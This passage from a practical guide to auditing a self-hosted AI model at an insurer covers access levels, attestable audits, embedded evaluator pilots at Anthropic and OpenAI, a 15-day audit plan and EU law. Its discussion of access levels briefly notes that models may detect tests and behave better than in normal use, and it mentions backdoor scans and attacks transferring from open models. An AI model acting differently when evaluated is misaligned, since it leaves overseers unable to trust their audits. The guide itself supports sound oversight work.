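In the example of the altered template, the nightly hash check missed the change for nine days. The people who ran the server had also designed the check, and they had overlooked a way around it. In an audit, someone who neither built nor runs the system compares it with written criteria, keeps the evidence and reports whatever doesn't match.

### Why the audit should take place where the model runs

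A developer's published results describe the model as the developer tested it, but the insurer runs a quantised copy with its own system prompt, document search, filters and email tool. OpenAI says that a modern model's performance also depends on the environment and the setup around it. An audit of the published model would miss an open port, an outdated document permission or a rewritten template, because none of these is in the weights.

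An auditor who works on the insurer's premises can read real prompts and documents without sending any customer data outside. The insurer also holds the weights and the logs, so it can let an auditor examine more than a customer of a hosted service could. Because no provider watches the traffic for abuse, nobody will notice a pattern of misuse unless the insurer or its auditor looks for it.

### Objections to auditing in place

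An insurer that audits itself has an interest in passing. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against self-confirmation, and the nightly hash check shows why an operator needs them. EU insurance law already requires insurers to have an internal audit function independent of daily operations. That helps if the auditors report to the board rather than the head of IT, but they still work for the insurer and may know little about AI.

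Passing an audit can also create false confidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Most of the insurer's questions are simpler and have definite answers, such as whether an employee's key can open the model-creation route. But a backdoor scan or a manipulation test gives only an estimate, so the audit report should list such estimates separately and should not award an overall "pass".

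A third worry is that the auditor becomes a new route for leaks. METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but calls both near-misses. The insurer doesn't need to keep its model's weights secret, because they are already public, but it does have to protect customers' files and the list of unfixed flaws. It can lend the auditor a laptop and a desk, give her an account that expires, and let only the finished report leave the building.

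Small operators may also lack the skills to audit a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hiring outside experts is harder than for a financial audit because, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report. Without such standards, the insurer can't rely on how bidders label their services. It should ask each one for an anonymised report from an earlier audit and check whether the findings include evidence that someone else could reproduce.

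These objections are good reasons to limit the claims made in an audit and to involve outsiders, but not to skip the audit. Without it, the insurer's model would have the same flaws and the insurer would know less about them.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor can have. In the paper, "black-box" means access to outputs only, and "outside-the-box" means access to records and staff.

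| Access | What the auditor can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send requests and judge the answers | Rare triggers, and whether the model or a filter stopped a request |
| White-box | Read the weights and internal calculations, run stronger attacks and fine-tune a copy | Wrong permissions, skipped approvals and careless habits |
| Records and staff | Read configurations, training data, logs and earlier tests, and question employees | Faults that nobody recorded or noticed |

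White-box attacks are stronger mainly because they can use the gradient, a calculation that shows how small changes to the input would affect the output. An auditor who sees only outputs has to try changes one after another. Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because a token can't change gradually, but Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models. Anyone can download the insurer's model and develop white-box attacks on it. If the insurer gave its auditor only outputs, she would have less access than an attacker.

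Internal calculations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal calculations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against the fault than a set of neutral answers. The insurer could test in the same way whether a language model's internal calculations reveal a claimant's nationality. A negative result might only mean that the classifier was too simple, so this test can support the paired tests for bias but not replace them.

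*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, argues that output-only access, the simplest method, is the necessary minimum for an informative audit. Such access shows how the system really behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because Casper and colleagues also want auditors to test outputs. They disagree mainly about how much access is enough.

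Casper and colleagues reviewed existing techniques rather than having two teams audit the same model with different levels of access, so they can't say how many more faults white-box access would find. Three of them also worked for Apollo Research, which carries out such evaluations. Microsoft's backdoor scanner supports their case for white-box access, since it needs the model's attention values.

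Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also used internal data to estimate how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which nobody could have done from the models' answers alone.

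Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond a finished model's answers, which is that models may detect when they are being tested. They may then behave better than they do in normal use. It is uncertain how far this applies to a model the size of the insurer's, but guarding against it takes little work. The auditor can build test requests from real ones, with the customers' details replaced, send them through the normal gateway during working hours, and compare the answers with those in the logs.

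The insurer should start by reviewing its records and talking to its staff, because this will reveal most of the faults in its own setup at little cost. It should also always test the model's outputs. White-box tests are worth paying for when the insurer changes the model's weights, especially after fine-tuning.

### Who should carry out the audit

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | Use at the insurer |
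|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the business and can return every quarter | Works for the company and may lack AI skills | Checks of access, configuration and logs |
| Contracted testers | Bring special skills and a fresh view | The insurer chooses and pays them, and they see only a few weeks | Before the first launch and once a year |
| Resident outside auditors | See decisions as staff make them | Cost a great deal and may grow close to the staff | Hard to justify for one model |
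| Audit in protected hardware | Proves which model produced a result | Doesn't show that the tests were good | When an outsider needs proof |

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are a useful start for a contract, but a contracted tester who hopes to be hired again next year still depends on the insurer to some degree. The board should therefore appoint the tester, agree a fixed fee regardless of the result, and change firms every few years.

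### Proving which model the auditor tested

A printed test result doesn't prove that the insurer ran the tests on the model it uses. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a proof based on the protected hardware areas and attestation described earlier for customer data:

1. The protected area starts from published software, creates an encryption key and proves with a hardware signature which software is running.
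2. The model's owner and the auditor check this proof. The owner then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted tests. Neither can read what the other sent.
3. The area runs the tests in a sandbox and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. A public log stores the statement.
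5. When somebody uses the model later, another protected area checks the model's hash against the log before it answers.

The prototype ran an eight-billion-weight model at 4 bits on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics card, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At those speeds, 3,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take nearly six days instead of about 75 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics processors could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

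The proof depends on the hardware maker, and attacks such as TEE.fail have extracted the signing keys of some protected processors. The protocol also lets an owner audit a quantised copy and deploy the full model, assuming that the copy approximates the full model. The quantisation attacks and bias studies described earlier are good reasons to reject that assumption and audit the exact version in use.

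For its own purposes, the insurer can check the model with much less work than attestation requires. The auditor hashes the running files herself, compares them with the approved values and controls the tests. Attestation becomes useful when a regulator or business partner doesn't trust the insurer and can't send anyone to check.

### What the Anthropic and OpenAI terms show

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own staff. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Both companies built the models being audited and want to keep their inner workings secret. The insurer has few such secrets, but the terms of their audits show where conflicts arise.

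| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Selected models, data and approved staff |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
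| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out that pilot's terms in detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's rules on redaction and on conversations with staff.

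According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on evidence that readers can't see. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

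Critics of OpenAI's programme object to its limits on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its pilot isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

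Transluce's agreement with OpenAI contains a good safeguard against such limits. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce then reports what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report.

The insurer can adapt these terms. It may remove customers' details and unfixed flaws from any version of the report that leaves the company, but it may not remove a finding because it is embarrassing. The board gets the full report. The auditor may speak to any employee without a manager present. The report lists every request for access that the insurer refused.

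### A 15-day audit plan

Suppose the insurer hires an outside tester for 15 working days and assigns an internal auditor to help. The plan covers the chat model, including its document search and email tool, and the separate claims-flagging model.

| Part | What the auditor does | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Writes down the systems, permitted tasks, criteria and anything the audit leaves out | 1 |
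| Model identity | Hashes the running files, compares them with the approved values and tries to reproduce published scores | 2 |
| Configuration | Compares the start-up command, template in memory, system prompt, filters and open ports with the approved record | 1 |
| Access rights | Compares real accounts with the permission table and tries to load an unapproved model on a test copy | 2 |
| Security tests | Runs the outside connection tests, the simulated hijacking script and whole conversations that attempt misuse | 3 |
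| Bias tests | Repeats the paired tests and the comparison of flag rates on claims that nobody used for tuning | 3 |
| Log sample | Checks 300 emails and 100 document searches from the past 30 days | 2 |
| Findings | Records the evidence, severity, owner and deadline for each fault | 1 |

Hashes prove that the server has the right files, but not that it runs them correctly. A wrong template, a faulty conversion or a setting that cuts off long inputs can make a genuine model perform worse without any error message. CAISI checked for such problems when it ran an 8-bit quantised version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. It reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. This ruled out errors in the setup and showed that quantisation had not significantly reduced performance.

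The insurer's auditor should do the same on a copy of the server, with the developer's settings and without the insurer's system prompt. The wording of the test prompt matters, as CAISI's scores on its mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the developer's own prompt. Suppose the developer reports 80 per cent on a test with 200 questions. A rough margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.055

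A score between about 74 and 86 per cent is therefore no cause for concern, but if the model scored 70 per cent, the auditor would test the full-precision version. If that scores 80 per cent, quantisation is the likely cause of the drop. If it also scores 70, the fault is probably in the template or the server. A matching score does not show whether the model has backdoors or weakened refusals, which need their own tests.

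For the log sample, the auditor should draw the emails from the email tool's own records and then look for the matching entries on the log server. If she drew them from the log server, she could not discover missing entries. If all 300 emails have a valid approval, the rule of three implies that up to 1 per cent of all emails could still lack one, or up to four of the 400 that staff send each day. She should also check how quickly people approved the emails, because nobody can read a full email in two seconds.

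### A sample finding

The insurer should fix the meaning of each severity level before the audit starts, so that nobody has to argue about a deadline afterwards.

| Severity | Meaning | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone without a key can change the model or obtain customer data | 24 hours, or the system goes offline |
| High | Any employee can do so, or the model puts a group of customers at an unjustified disadvantage | 7 days |
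| Medium | Harm requires a second failure or an administrator's rights | 30 days |
| Low | A record is wrong, but the control works | 90 days |

A finding might then read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An ordinary employee's key can create models through the gateway. |
| Criterion | The approved configuration allows employees to use only chat and embeddings. |
| Evidence | On 24 November at 10:15, the auditor created a model on the test copy with a claims handler's key. The production gateway has the same route settings. An update on 3 November had replaced the list of permitted routes. |
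| Effect | Any of 600 employees could add a model with a hidden instruction in its template, or exploit a flaw in the code that converts uploaded files. |
| Past use | The gateway's log shows no call to this route between 3 and 24 November. |
| Severity | High. The gateway accepts connections only from the internal network and requires a key, so the finding isn't critical. |
| Correction | The platform engineers restore the list by 1 December and add a test of every route to the update procedure. |
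| Retest | The auditor repeats the call on the test copy, and an engineer compares the production settings. |

The entry gives enough detail for another person to repeat the test. It also separates what the auditor demonstrated from what could happen, and it includes the log check the insurer can use to find out whether it has an incident to investigate.

Only the auditor should close a finding, and only after a retest. If the insurer decides not to fix a fault, a named manager has to accept the risk in writing, with a fixed expiry date. The insurer has to audit the affected parts again after a serious incident, when a new group starts using the model, or when it introduces new weights or a new quantisation format, adapter, template or tool. An ordinary update of the server software needs only the identity, configuration and connection checks. If none of these events occurs, the insurer should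 repeat the whole audit once a year.

### What EU law requires

If the insurer operates in the EU, some of this work is compulsory. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required insurers to test the IT systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, using independent testers from inside or outside the company. The GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks to individuals before they process health data on a large scale.

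The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on the use and on the organisation's role. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system for its work a deployer, and one that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name a provider. The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
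| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties as well. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them, so the insurer's lawyer should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

Annex III covers systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't cover a model that drafts letters. It doesn't clearly cover a model that only selects claims for manual review, but it would if the insurer also used the model's scores to set premiums. The insurer should record its classification and the reasons for it.

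A deployer of a high-risk system has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure the data it enters is relevant. It has to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs for at least six months, so a 30-day limit would be too short. It must also inform its employees and the people the system helps to make decisions about. A health insurer that uses such a system for risk assessment or pricing must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

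Bias tests can conflict with data protection, because the GDPR forbids using data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards and only if other data, including invented data, wouldn't be enough. An insurer that isn't such a provider can't assume this permission covers it. That is another reason to start with invented customers. EU law against racial discrimination in services applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

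### When fine-tuning makes the insurer a provider

Fine-tuning can give an operator a provider's duties in two ways. The first is by modifying a general-purpose model heavily enough. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If they can't find out the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

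Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and token. Suppose the insurer's 20,000 letters contain 500 tokens each and the model goes through them three times, which makes 30 million tokens:

6 × 30 billion weights × 30 million tokens ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about 6,000 times below the limit, so the insurer doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model.

Whether an organisation counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends more on the system's purpose than on the computation used in training. A deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer adapted its chat model to set health premiums, it would take on a provider's duties however little it trained the model. The same applies if it develops its own pricing model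 and puts it into service. A provider has to document the system, manage its risks and show that it meets the Act's requirements before use, which is far more work than a deployer has.

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | How to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks | Voluntary guidance without a certificate |
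| NIST control overlays | Specific security controls for different kinds of AI system | Voluntary for private companies, and still incomplete |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities and regular reviews | Voluntary standard that outside bodies can certify |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (2026) | Baseline security for AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Voluntary European standard |

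A law, a customer's contract or a regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. Following such a standard still doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. Only standards that the EU has officially recognised for that purpose give a provider a legal presumption that its system meets the requirements they cover.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a process for managing AI, with owners, records and reviews, but not that a particular model resists manipulation or treats customers fairly. The insurer could hold the certificate and still have the open route from the sample finding, although a working process should catch it at the next review.

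ETSI EN 304 223 is closer to the insurer's technical work. Its 13 principles cover supply chains, testing, updates, monitoring and the disposal of data and models, and it separates the duties of developers from those of operators. The NIST framework is less specific but broader, since it also includes fairness. The insurer should use the ETSI standard as the checklist for its security tests and the NIST framework to decide which risks to deal with first. It needs an ISO certificate only if customers or business partners ask for one. Otherwise, it could spend the money on more days of testing.
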